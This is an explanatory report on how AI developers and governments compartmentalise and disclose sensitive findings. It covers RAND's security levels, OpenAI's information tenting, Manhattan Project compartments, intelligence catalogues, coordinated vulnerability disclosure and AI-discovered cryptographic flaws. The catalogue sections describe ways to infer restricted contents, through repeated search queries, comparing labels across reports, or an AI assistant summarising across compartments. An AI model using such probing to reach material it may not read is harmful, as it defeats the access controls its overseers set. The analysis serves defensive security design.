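RAND defines five insight security levels, each designed to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before, and illustrates them with an invented company. The company's training team has a recipe that saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, because her team is deciding which data to prioritise.

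| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | What Dr Chen receives | What an intruder on her account gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | The full recipe, in a chat channel that dozens of employees can read | The full recipe |
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | The full recipe, from the training team's repository | The recipe and the insights of every other team |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | The summary and her own team's material |
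| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a malicious employee | A sanitised summary, through a monitored channel | The same, but requests to many compartments raise an alarm |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million | A sanitised summary, after two people approve it | The same, in a copy that the company can trace to her |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion | A sanitised summary, on a storage device handed over in person | The same, and no network route to the training team |

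Level 1 is ordinary good security, such as encrypted messages and a second login step. The company knows who has logged in, but any employee can still read any insight.

At level 2, Dr Chen no longer has access to the training team's repository. She asks her manager, who passes the request to the head of the training team. The head decides that a summary is enough. The decision depends on managers' judgement and company habit, so a team leader in a hurry could still send her the whole recipe.

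At Level 3, those habits become formal compartments with codewords: ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for the data team. Members sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and the login system enforces the membership lists. ALPINE's owner authorises the request for a summary, and an ALPINE researcher writes it. Monitoring software flags the transfer because nothing has passed between the two compartments before.

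At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. The operating system also tracks any document Dr Chen bases on the summary and blocks her from exporting it. At level 5, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Dr Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who may see that it exists but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the reply, and a security officer reviews it.

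Dr Chen receives much the same summary at every level from 2 upwards, and so does anyone who takes over her account. RAND states that an attacker with full control of SUMMIT's servers at level 4 would learn nothing about ALPINE, but it overlooks the summary, which is stored on those servers and encrypted with SUMMIT's keys. The cheap step from level 1 to level 2 therefore adds the most protection against the theft of a single account. The higher levels matter against someone who can do more, such as a spy on the staff who asks several teams for material or a state that controls a whole network.

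The summary also relies on a human decision at every level. In the Bell–LaPadula model, the writer is a trusted user who moves information from ALPINE to people outside it. If the writer misjudges what the summary reveals, separate keys and buildings will not correct the mistake. The writer may also leave out something Dr Chen needed, and she would have trouble noticing because she has never seen the recipe.

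Stronger protection also affects daily life, and RAND expects staff to start noticing the constraints at level 3. That level bans the use of personal devices for AI research and introduces software to detect unusual behaviour. Level 4 adds restrictions on foreign travel, compulsory reporting of some personal relationships, and searches when staff leave secure areas. Level 5 forbids remote work on insights and may require people to live on site. Level 5 would probably also need government help, for example with vetting staff. RAND acknowledges that confining people to one compartment is especially hard in AI research, where researchers often have to combine ideas from several fields.

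The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2 and on the need for compartments. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Most of the experts from intelligence work considered these essential against foreign states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Measures that would slow research or damage a company's culture were also highly controversial. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that these measures would be very disruptive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified the disruption.

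RAND's list of participants includes one specialist in AI research, one in AI safety, and eight in security engineering or leadership. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which defences security professionals trust than of how much restriction a research team can tolerate. Dr Chen's story does not show this either, because RAND does not estimate how long she would wait at each level.

### Tenting at OpenAI

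OpenAI began using strict compartments before RAND published its levels. In July 2025 the Financial Times, relying on unnamed people close to the company, described a system called "information tenting". Only staff admitted to a project could see that project's code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could also discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection.

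Some staff found the tents hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. When a single compartment covers a whole project, the company can't give a colleague one fact without showing them the rest. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun giving more people access to only the parts they needed. SiliconANGLE adds that the system slowed development and made work between teams harder, but there are no published figures for the delay.

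The reasons for the clampdown are disputed. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI sped up its plans after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* notes that the company described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to one incident. Tents would do little against distillation, since a rival can collect answers from the public product without seeing any internal documents.

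### Developers' practice in 2026

More recent accounts suggest that OpenAI's compartments had large gaps. Five people familiar with its practices told The Indian Express that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of their complaints predate ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so they may partly describe a time before the tents. A company can also guard a few prominent projects closely while leaving its shared code open, the pattern RAND warns against. One of the newspaper's sources said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The company says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

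Anthropic has publicly described one of its boundaries. In October 2026 it gave staff from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access to its offices and systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic employees may share information with them except in certain categories, which act as compartments. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, one of these is "model architectures", the internal designs of Anthropic's models, which the company considers especially likely to leak.

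OpenAI also guards its model designs. In autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking design information to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The three dispute this and say that the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about possible new designs that might make AI systems harder to understand or control. The dispute shows how much a need-to-know rule depends on who defines the need, since a security officer may think that few people need to know about an architecture, while a safety researcher may think that outside specialists need to know about it before anyone builds it.

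Outside evaluators pose a further problem because they may work for several developers and could carry secrets from one to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second idea resembles RAND's level 5 rule against belonging to two top compartments. It would reduce the risk of leaks to rivals, but it would also make it harder for one team to compare two developers' safety practices directly.

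### What compartments cost the Manhattan Project

The evidence about tenting comes from a few unnamed people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, left a much fuller record of how compartments affect research. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, called compartmentalisation the heart of security in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. His rule was that people learned what they needed for their own job and nothing else. Groves argued that this also made the project efficient, because it kept scientists working on the bomb instead of pursuing whatever interested them.

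Routine production partly supports his efficiency argument. At Oak Ridge, young women adjusted the controls of machines that separated uranium, without knowing what the machines were for. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, recalled that they outproduced a team of physicists using the same equipment, because the physicists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

Groves had to compromise at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Edward Condon, its associate director, resigned in 1943 after about six weeks, largely because of the security rules. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, insisted on regular meetings where scientists could discuss the whole laboratory's problems, and Groves reluctantly accepted them. Scientists inside Los Alamos could therefore talk fairly freely, but strict barriers separated them from the project's other sites.

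This openness helped spies, though it is hard to say how much. The physicist Klaus Fuchs attended the laboratory's discussions and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stricter compartments would have let him see less, but he worked on implosion, the technique that set off that bomb, so he would have passed a need-to-know test for some of the most valuable material he gave away.

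The scientists' case against compartments includes a near miss at the Oak Ridge plant. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, the army wanted to keep the plant's staff ignorant of how the bomb worked, and they did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with far less material than dry uranium. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, realised that their plans for handling it were dangerous. The army then let Feynman explain the physics to the staff, and the engineers redesigned the plant.

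Feynman also described a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing why. They completed three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what the work was for, they completed nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman credited the explanation, but the soldiers also found better ways to organise the calculations, so secrecy may not account for the whole difference. Unlike the machine operators at Oak Ridge, they had room to improve their method, and knowing the purpose of the work gave them a reason to do so.

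Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first urged the American government to study atomic weapons, made a broader complaint to Congress after the war. He said compartments had delayed the realisation that the project could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the necessary facts were split between groups. Szilard was a long-standing opponent of Groves, and nobody can test his claim by rerunning the project without compartments. But he described a problem missing from RAND's example, in which Dr Chen knew that the recipe existed and which team to ask about it. Szilard's colleagues could not request a fact if they did not know another group had found it.

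## Catalogues that list a document without showing it

Circulating a list of titles is the obvious remedy for the problem Szilard described, because it tells people what they can ask for, but a title can itself reveal the secret. For example, if an AI developer's internal list includes "Skipping the Second Filtering Stage Halves Training Cost", anyone who reads the list learns the finding without opening the report.

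A catalogue lets an organisation choose how much to tell people about a document they aren't allowed to read. The *IC Data Management Lexicon*, a glossary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines a catalogue as a curated collection of metadata, or information describing a document, such as its title, date and owner. A catalogue separates discovery (learning that a document exists) from access (permission to read it).

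The team that owns a report writes an entry for it and decides who may see the entry. A colleague searches the entries, finds one that looks relevant and sends the owner a request explaining why they need the report. The owner can agree, refuse or offer a shorter version. If the owner agrees, the system releases a copy and logs who received it, when and why. The entry has its own sensitivity level, normally lower than the report's, so whoever writes it is a trusted user in the Bell–LaPadula sense.

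### The American defence catalogue

The US Department of Defense requires its staff to mark every technical document with one of the six distribution statements in its Instruction 5230.24.

| Statement | Permitted audience |
| --- | --- |
| A | Anyone, because officials have approved the document for public release |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
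| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only readers whom the controlling office approves |

The letters do not run in order from open to closed. NASA may read a B document but not a D document, while a company that makes missiles for the department may read D but not B. Neither audience contains the other, as with the labels in a lattice. Statements B to E also give a reason and a date and name the controlling office, while F gives only the date and the office. The standard reasons include export control, proprietary information and "vulnerability information", so a reader can learn from the marking alone that a report describes a weakness.

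The Defense Technical Information Center collects these reports and runs the catalogue. Authors submit a standard form with the title, abstract and subject terms. They give separate security classifications for the report, the abstract and the form, so a Secret report can have an unclassified abstract that many more people may read. The centre's traditional reference numbers begin with AD-A for public reports, AD-B for unclassified reports with limited distribution, and AD-C for classified ones. A registered user who finds a limited report but is outside its permitted audience can ask the centre to forward a request to the controlling office.

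The centre also used to keep a register of each user's approved fields of interest. A contractor listed the subjects its work required, a government sponsor approved the list, and the centre checked orders for classified reports against it. The sponsor decided need-to-know once for a whole subject, so the owner did not have to judge every order. This was crude, since a firm approved for "guidance systems" could order guidance reports that had nothing to do with its contract. The register also recorded in one place what each contractor was working on, which would have been useful to a foreign intelligence service.

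### Intelligence sharing after 9/11

The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that US intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew before the 2001 attacks. In January 2000 the National Security Agency held information that would have helped identify the future hijacker Nawaf al-Hazmi, but it had not distributed the information and nobody asked for it. The commission argued that need-to-know rules assume officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted agencies to replace the need-to-know culture with one of sharing.

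Congress created ODNI later that year to coordinate the agencies. Thomas Fingar, its first deputy director for analysis, said that finding existing intelligence had been a matter of luck. In *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis* (Fingar, 2008), he recalled analysts relying on shoeboxes of notes and on the people they happened to know. Agencies could also mark a report "originator controlled", which meant nobody could pass it on without their consent. In *From Mandate to Results* (Fingar, 2024), he recounts a long fight to loosen these restrictions. His side argued that analysts, rather than the agencies that collect intelligence, should decide what analysts need.

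ODNI's *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information Within the Intelligence Community* (2009), known as Directive 501, requires each agency to make what it collects and writes discoverable by approved staff of the other agencies. Those staff must search for relevant material and request what they find. An agency may limit the metadata it lists, but the description must let a searcher judge whether the material is relevant and must explain how to request the rest.

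Directive 501 also shifts the burden of proof to the steward, a senior official who decides on each request. The steward must accept the requester's account of their need unless there is specific information against it. To refuse on grounds of risk, the steward must point to specific facts showing that the risk significantly outweighs the need. The steward must also weigh the risk of refusing, such as an analyst giving the president a mistaken judgement.

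Appeals follow ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009). The steward has 10 working days to explain a refusal in writing, and the requester's agency then has 5 days to consult the requester. Review boards from the two agencies have 7 days to settle the dispute and 3 more to pass it upward, and the Director's staff have 15 days to check the file. A dispute can take 40 working days to reach the Director, who has no deadline. Urgent cases can go faster.

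### Did sharing improve?

The main catalogue for finished intelligence is the Library of National Intelligence, which began taking in documents around the end of 2007. By March 2008 it was adding 2,500 to 3,000 a day. An analyst can use it to find all the reports on a subject, including those they aren't allowed to open, and to learn who has access. Fingar also described recommendations, like those of an online bookshop, showing what other readers of a report found useful.

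In an interview reposted by Price (2011) in *InformationnSharing*, David Shedd, deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, credited the Library with helping analysts in different agencies form networks around shared subjects. But Shedd was promoting a programme that his own agency took part in, and he gave no measurements.

An outside inspection, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Dissemination of DoD Intelligence Information* (2014), was more mixed. It found that the National Security Agency was routinely sending reports to the Library. The Library rejected some because of duplicates, invalid dates or badly formatted metadata, and agency staff corrected them by hand. Anyone with an account on the agencies' top-secret network could search the Library, but readers needed separate approval of their "mission need" to open the most sensitive categories. Only two of seven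 planned phases were complete, covering finished analysis and ordinary intelligence reports. Work on sensitive reports was under way, and nobody had yet planned how to add images, databases, unfinished analysis or raw data.

Inspectors also questioned a small group of National Security Agency staff from a list of the Library's users. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 22 people. Of these, 95 percent had received no training in the Library and 23 percent said they never used it, though only 5 percent rated their experience negatively. A small sample picked by judgement is weak evidence about analysts in general, but the answers suggest that some people with the right to discover documents weren't looking for them.

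The wider goal took much longer. ODNI's *IC Information Environment (IC IE) Data Strategy*, for 2017 to 2021, still aimed to free data from individual agencies' systems so that others could discover it. In 2024 Federal News Network's *Intel community aims to get data house in order* described data scattered across 18 agencies. That June, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Data Management* ordered every agency to list all its data in a common catalogue. Finished reports almost certainly became easier to find after 2007, but the evidence doesn't show how often owners then handed them over. The review boards have to record every request and its outcome, but ODNI does not appear to have published the totals, which would answer the question.

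### An entry for an evaluation report

No AI developer is publicly known to run a catalogue of this kind. Suppose that one does and that all its research staff can search the entries. Its security team has tested how well an unreleased model, M5, can attack the software that runs industrial plants, and has written a restricted report.

| Field | Entry | What it reveals to someone who may not read the report |
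| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | EV-2026-0147 | The company has probably produced at least 147 evaluation reports this year |
| Title | Evaluation of M5 on industrial control software | M5 exists, and the company tests for this ability |
| Date | 14 October 2026 | M5 was ready for testing by early autumn |
| Authors | Two security researchers and a water engineer | The test probably involved water treatment |
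| Abstract | Compares M5 working alone with M5 helped by an expert | The design of the test, but not the result |
| Subject terms | Cybersecurity; infrastructure | Little, though a product's name here would point to a target |
| Label | Highly restricted; FLAWS | The testers found at least one unrepaired flaw |
| Length | 212 pages and nine attachments | The team had a lot to report |
| Related documents | Letter to a supplier | Another company has something to repair |
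| Owner | Evaluation team, with a named contact | Whom to ask, and whom a spy should approach |
| Other versions | Two-page summary | The searcher may be able to get what they need without the full report |
| Next review | 14 April 2027 | The company expects the danger to have fallen by then |

The abstract carefully leaves out the result, but the authors, the compartment and the letter to a supplier together suggest that M5 found a real flaw in a water company's equipment. This is classification by compilation within a single record. The developer could list a team instead of individual authors and remove the letter without making the report harder to find.

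The label is harder to fix. Under the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines, a worrying result is a reason to restrict a report more tightly. A searcher who compares the labels on M4's and M5's reports could therefore work out that M5 did much better. To prevent this, a developer could create the entry before the test begins and show the same label on every report in the series, whatever the result. The true label would still determine who can open the report.

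### Full title, codeword or no entry

A full title suits work whose existence is already public. If a developer has announced that it tests models for cyberattack skills, listing such a test by its full title reveals little and lets colleagues find it by subject.

When the subject is sensitive, the developer could list the report under a neutral codeword with a contact name, such as "HERON 7, ask the evaluation team". Codewords protect the subject only if people choose them at random. In 1940 the British scientist R. V. Jones learned that a German navigation system was called Wotan. A colleague told him that Wotan was a god with one eye, and Jones correctly guessed that the system used a single radio beam. But someone searching for "water treatment" will not find HERON 7, so the entry would probably fail Directive 501's requirement that searchers be able to judge relevance. Adding a broad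 subject term helps, and so does having a librarian cleared to see every full title, who can tell the owner that someone is looking for related work.

The remaining option is to leave the document out of the catalogue. The Defense Department runs "unacknowledged" special access programmes, whose existence is classified. Under Directive 501, an agency head may exempt material from discovery if confirming that it exists would endanger sources or methods, subject to the Director's decision. When members of the public ask for such records, an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that they exist, which Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Intelligent design* calls a "Glomar" response. This works only if the agency gives the same reply whether or not a record exists. A search page that returns "access denied" for hidden files and "no results" for files that do not exist reveals the hidden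 ones, as does a gap in a series of report numbers.

Some people still need to be able to find hidden material. ODNI allows agencies to list exempt data in a separate catalogue, and members of the review boards can normally see exempt material and request it for a colleague. At an AI developer with no equivalent, two teams could study the same dangerous flaw without knowing about each other's work. Most evaluation reports can probably be listed with a plain title and a vague abstract. Leaving out the entry makes sense mainly when it would be hazardous for others to know about the work at all, for example because rivals would learn that an approach they had given up on can succeed.

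Names pose a similar problem in a proposed registry with four levels of access. *The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026), by Ben, Rahav and colleagues at the anti-fraud company Charm Security, proposes a catalogue of the psychological tricks behind scams. Any authenticated researcher or defender could read descriptions of the tricks. Records of what makes victims susceptible would go only to vetted banks, telephone companies, victim-support groups and police, under signed agreements. The full scripts for interrupting a scam would go to partners who use them. Anyone could cite the overall severity scores, but only accredited contributors could see how the formula weights its parts. Users would have to keep audit logs and could lose access for misuse, and the operator would publish a yearly report on approvals, withdrawals and confirmed misuse.

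The proposal sensibly ranks its material by how much it would help an attacker, but its access rules cover the contents of records and leave open who may see their names. One example of a victim record is "Social Isolation with Authority Bias", which Ben and colleagues acknowledge could serve as a targeting recipe. Showing that name in an open index would defeat much of the restriction. Contributor accreditation is still at the pilot stage, so it is not yet known how well the agreements work in practice.

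### How catalogues fail in use

Owners have reasons to refuse requests or to leave documents out of the catalogue. The 9/11 Commission observed that officials could be punished for sharing information wrongly but not for withholding it. Fingar met the same reluctance over a directory of analysts and their expertise, because managers feared that other offices would poach anyone they listed. A colleague then announced that only analysts listed in the directory would have funded posts, and Fingar discovered 1,200 more analysts than he had known about. A developer could similarly require a project to have an entry in the catalogue to receive its computing budget.

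Pressure to share can produce the opposite failure, in which owners approve everything. Directive 501 tells stewards to presume that a requester's need is genuine, and lets them approve some material in advance for automatic release. This speeds up access but leaves the log as the main protection, and a log deters misuse only if someone reads it. ODNI warned that agencies might have to limit the number of people who can retrieve documents to the number they can audit. The 2010 leak from a widely shared US network later showed how much a single authorised reader could take.

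Search software can also reveal the contents of a document that the catalogue is only meant to list. Some programs show a few lines of text around each match, and an AI assistant that works across compartments may summarise the whole report. Even a program that displays only the approved entry can reveal restricted information if it searches the full text. In the invented example, an employee could search for "M5" with the name of one water-treatment product after another and learn which products report EV-2026-0147 mentions by noting which searches bring it up. Indexing only the entries prevents this, but a researcher who searches for a word that the cataloguer left out will then miss the report.

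## Releasing a finding in stages to chosen outsiders

A catalogue helps colleagues who know to search it. Some findings matter most to outsiders, such as a company whose product has a security hole, and they can't ask for a report they have never heard of. Under controlled release, the holder of a finding decides whom to tell, in what order and on what conditions. The holder must also decide what each group receives, what event triggers the next stage and when the secrecy ends.

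### How security researchers disclose a software flaw

The usual model is coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever maintains the program, and both stay quiet until users can protect themselves.

| Recipient | What they receive | What opens the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program's maintainer | A full description, often with a working demonstration | The maintainer confirms the flaw |
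| Makers of other affected products | Enough detail to prepare their own fixes | The fixes are ready, or a deadline passes |
| All users | The fix and a short notice of how serious the flaw is | Users have had time to install it |
| The public | The technical details | Nothing further |

Many flaws involve only one program, so the second row does not apply to them. In October 2026, for example, an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin Core, the main software behind the Bitcoin network. Bitcoin Core's developers checked the finding and released patches before announcing it, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

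The deadline exists because some maintainers used to ignore reports for months while their users remained exposed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives maintainers 90 days to release a fix. If they do, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. Maintainers get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would fall. Outsiders learn that a report exists but not the details of the flaw.

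Even when a disclosure is well run, the details tend to leak once the fix is out. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He met 16 engineers at Microsoft in March, and the main suppliers released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to reveal the details at a conference in August and asked other experts not to speculate in public. On 21 July one of them published a good guess, and a security firm that already knew the details accidentally posted a confirmation. The details had stayed secret for less than two weeks after the announcement, though the fix was publicly available by then.

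### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Coordinated disclosure depends on a maintainer who can fix the problem. In late 2011, the US government tried to release a finding in stages even though nobody could fix the problem it revealed.

Two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature*.

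The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Officials announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011 and said they were preparing a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need. The board could only advise, and the work was unclassified. Both journals held the papers back, but *Science* made its cooperation depend on a workable plan for sharing the details.

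Nobody built the channel, which would have required someone to hold the full papers, judge applications from around the world and enforce the conditions. Fouchier estimated that over 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts needed the information, and he doubted that so many people could keep it confidential. Some of those experts worked in countries where the virus was circulating. Their governments supplied the samples on which flu research depends, and Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it saw too little benefit in return. An American list of approved readers could have revived that dispute. Under American freedom of information law, an agency that held the papers might also have had to release them on request.

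Export controls made the middle option even harder. Many countries require a licence to send sensitive technical information abroad, but they exempt basic research and material that is already public. Publishing a paper in full therefore avoids most of these rules. A methods section withheld from publication may lose the exemption, so emailing it to a colleague abroad could require a licence. The Dutch government argued that Fouchier needed a licence even to send his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government had been right.

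In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February, the World Health Organization brought 22 specialists and officials to Geneva. The group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because they saw no practical way to set up restricted access soon.

The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the two papers. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

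The board had new facts to consider as well as different options. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and board members heard more about how the results could help scientists monitor wild strains. The government had also just issued a policy for reviewing risky experiments before they reached a journal. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. It is hard to say how the vote would have gone if a restricted channel had existed. Some members still wanted one in March, but the government had spent three months trying to create it and had failed.

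### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Cryptography looks closer to software, because a broken algorithm can be replaced. Coordinated disclosure worked well for a mathematical flaw in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June 2026, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK from the American standards competition the next day, and no computers needed updating because the scheme was not in use.

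Flaws in an algorithm that is already in use are much harder to handle. Thousands of companies have built RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, into their own products, so no single maintainer can repair it. The remedy is to replace it everywhere with one of the newer "post-quantum" algorithms, designed to withstand quantum computers. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the work to preparing for the Y2K bug and described having to change every piece of software that communicates over the internet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that algorithms fixed in hardware may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime and that buyers might have to replace the equipment, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's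 lattice research* (2026).

Governments are therefore planning for migrations that take years. Under a June 2026 White House memo, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum methods of agreeing on encryption keys by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Other systems have until 2035. An earlier migration suggests that these dates are realistic. In 2005 Wang Xiaoyun and colleagues published a theoretical attack on SHA-1, an algorithm that browsers used to check that websites were genuine. Although the weakness was public, the main browsers didn't stop accepting SHA-1 until 2017.

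A 90-day deadline would expose almost everyone, but a nine-year deadline would be very hard to keep. Waiting also creates a risk that is rare with software flaws, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes practical. Later upgrades will not protect messages already recorded.

Mathematical flaws are easier to manage in one respect, though. A maintainer can't repair a program without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, but a bank can replace an algorithm without seeing the attack, as long as it knows which algorithm to replace and how urgently. In principle, the holder of such a finding could tell everyone what to do and share the method with only a handful of people.

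### Anthropic's lattice paper

In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world consequences. Its next big result turned out to have no such consequences, but the release still went badly.

On 15 November 2026, the night before about 20 cryptographers met for a workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee posted a 283-page paper in the group's chat channel. The employee asked them to share it only with close collaborators, according to CNN's *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic*. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* dates the sharing to 16 November. The US government also received drafts.

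The paper was about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are secure only if certain lattice problems are too hard even for a quantum computer. Anthropic's unreleased models had found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with problem size than that of earlier methods. It is much slower than those methods at the sizes in use and overtakes them only at far larger ones. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, Vadim Lyubashevsky, an IBM cryptographer who reviewed the work, said that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards.

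The workshop's participants began checking the paper overnight. Many of them then joined the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers that advises on how to disclose such findings. They had good reason to take their time, because even if a computer can check that a proof is correct, people still have to work out what the theorem means for the systems that banks and browsers use.

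Rumours soon overtook them. The dates below come mostly from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

- **25 November:** The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on major cryptographic discoveries.
- **29 November:** An Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's nearly empty website. About seven hours later he explained that he was only sharing the link. Elon Musk, replying to a claim that a lab had cracked RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, told his followers that he had heard this from a few people.
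- **29 November:** Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder who said he had been briefed on the paper, posted a coded fingerprint of its title. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning.
- **30 November:** NPR described the main result after speaking to three researchers who had reviewed it. Anthropic published four papers that evening, and the review group released its assessment soon afterwards.

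The paper had nothing to do with RSA. Its contents mostly stayed within the chosen group until the last day, but news that there was a finding leaked, and people assumed it was the worst discovery they could imagine. Boards demanded to know whether their companies were safe. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain firm Mysten Labs, said that people had lost two nights' sleep, written emergency plans and paid for consultants.

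Those who knew better had agreed to stay quiet and didn't know for how long. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the review group, told CNN that Anthropic's release date kept shifting and that the news wasn't the group's to share. Another early reader, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, however, said publicly on 30 November that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as people currently use them. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why Anthropic had left this reassurance to "random folks like me". Anthropic could have said in one sentence, several days earlier, that the paper did not concern RSA, and this would have revealed almost nothing about the result.

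Some critics thought Anthropic should have published at once. A fair comparison is from April 2024, when the researcher Yilei Chen openly posted a paper claiming a much stronger quantum attack on lattices. That paper also alarmed the field, but other experts found an error within eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Anyone with the training could check the claim because it was public, and the scare ended once the error was known. Open publication seems the better method for a result that no existing or foreseeable machine could use. The case for private review is that Anthropic could not be sure how far the attack in its own finding would extend until specialists had looked at it.

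### The weaknesses that are still secret

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their migration immediately. A US official said the warning concerned a discovery other than the lattice work, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Many readers had assumed the warning was about the lattice work.

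Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The dates might help a rival estimate how capable a model must be to find the same weaknesses.

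| Group | Anthropic's lattice paper | The withheld weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government | Received drafts before publication | Received reports from both companies, on undisclosed dates |
| Outside cryptographers | About 20 received the main paper on 15 or 16 November | No access that anyone has made public |
| Other companies | At least one cryptocurrency founder says he had a briefing | Cloudflare's chief executive says he had a briefing; eight companies backed the NSA's advice on 2 December |
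| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Commented publicly on the published papers | Heard from American officials; confirmed on 3 December that the discovery is valid |
| The public | Rumours from 25 November, then the papers on 30 November | A warning on 2 December and the companies' statement on 5 December, without names or methods |

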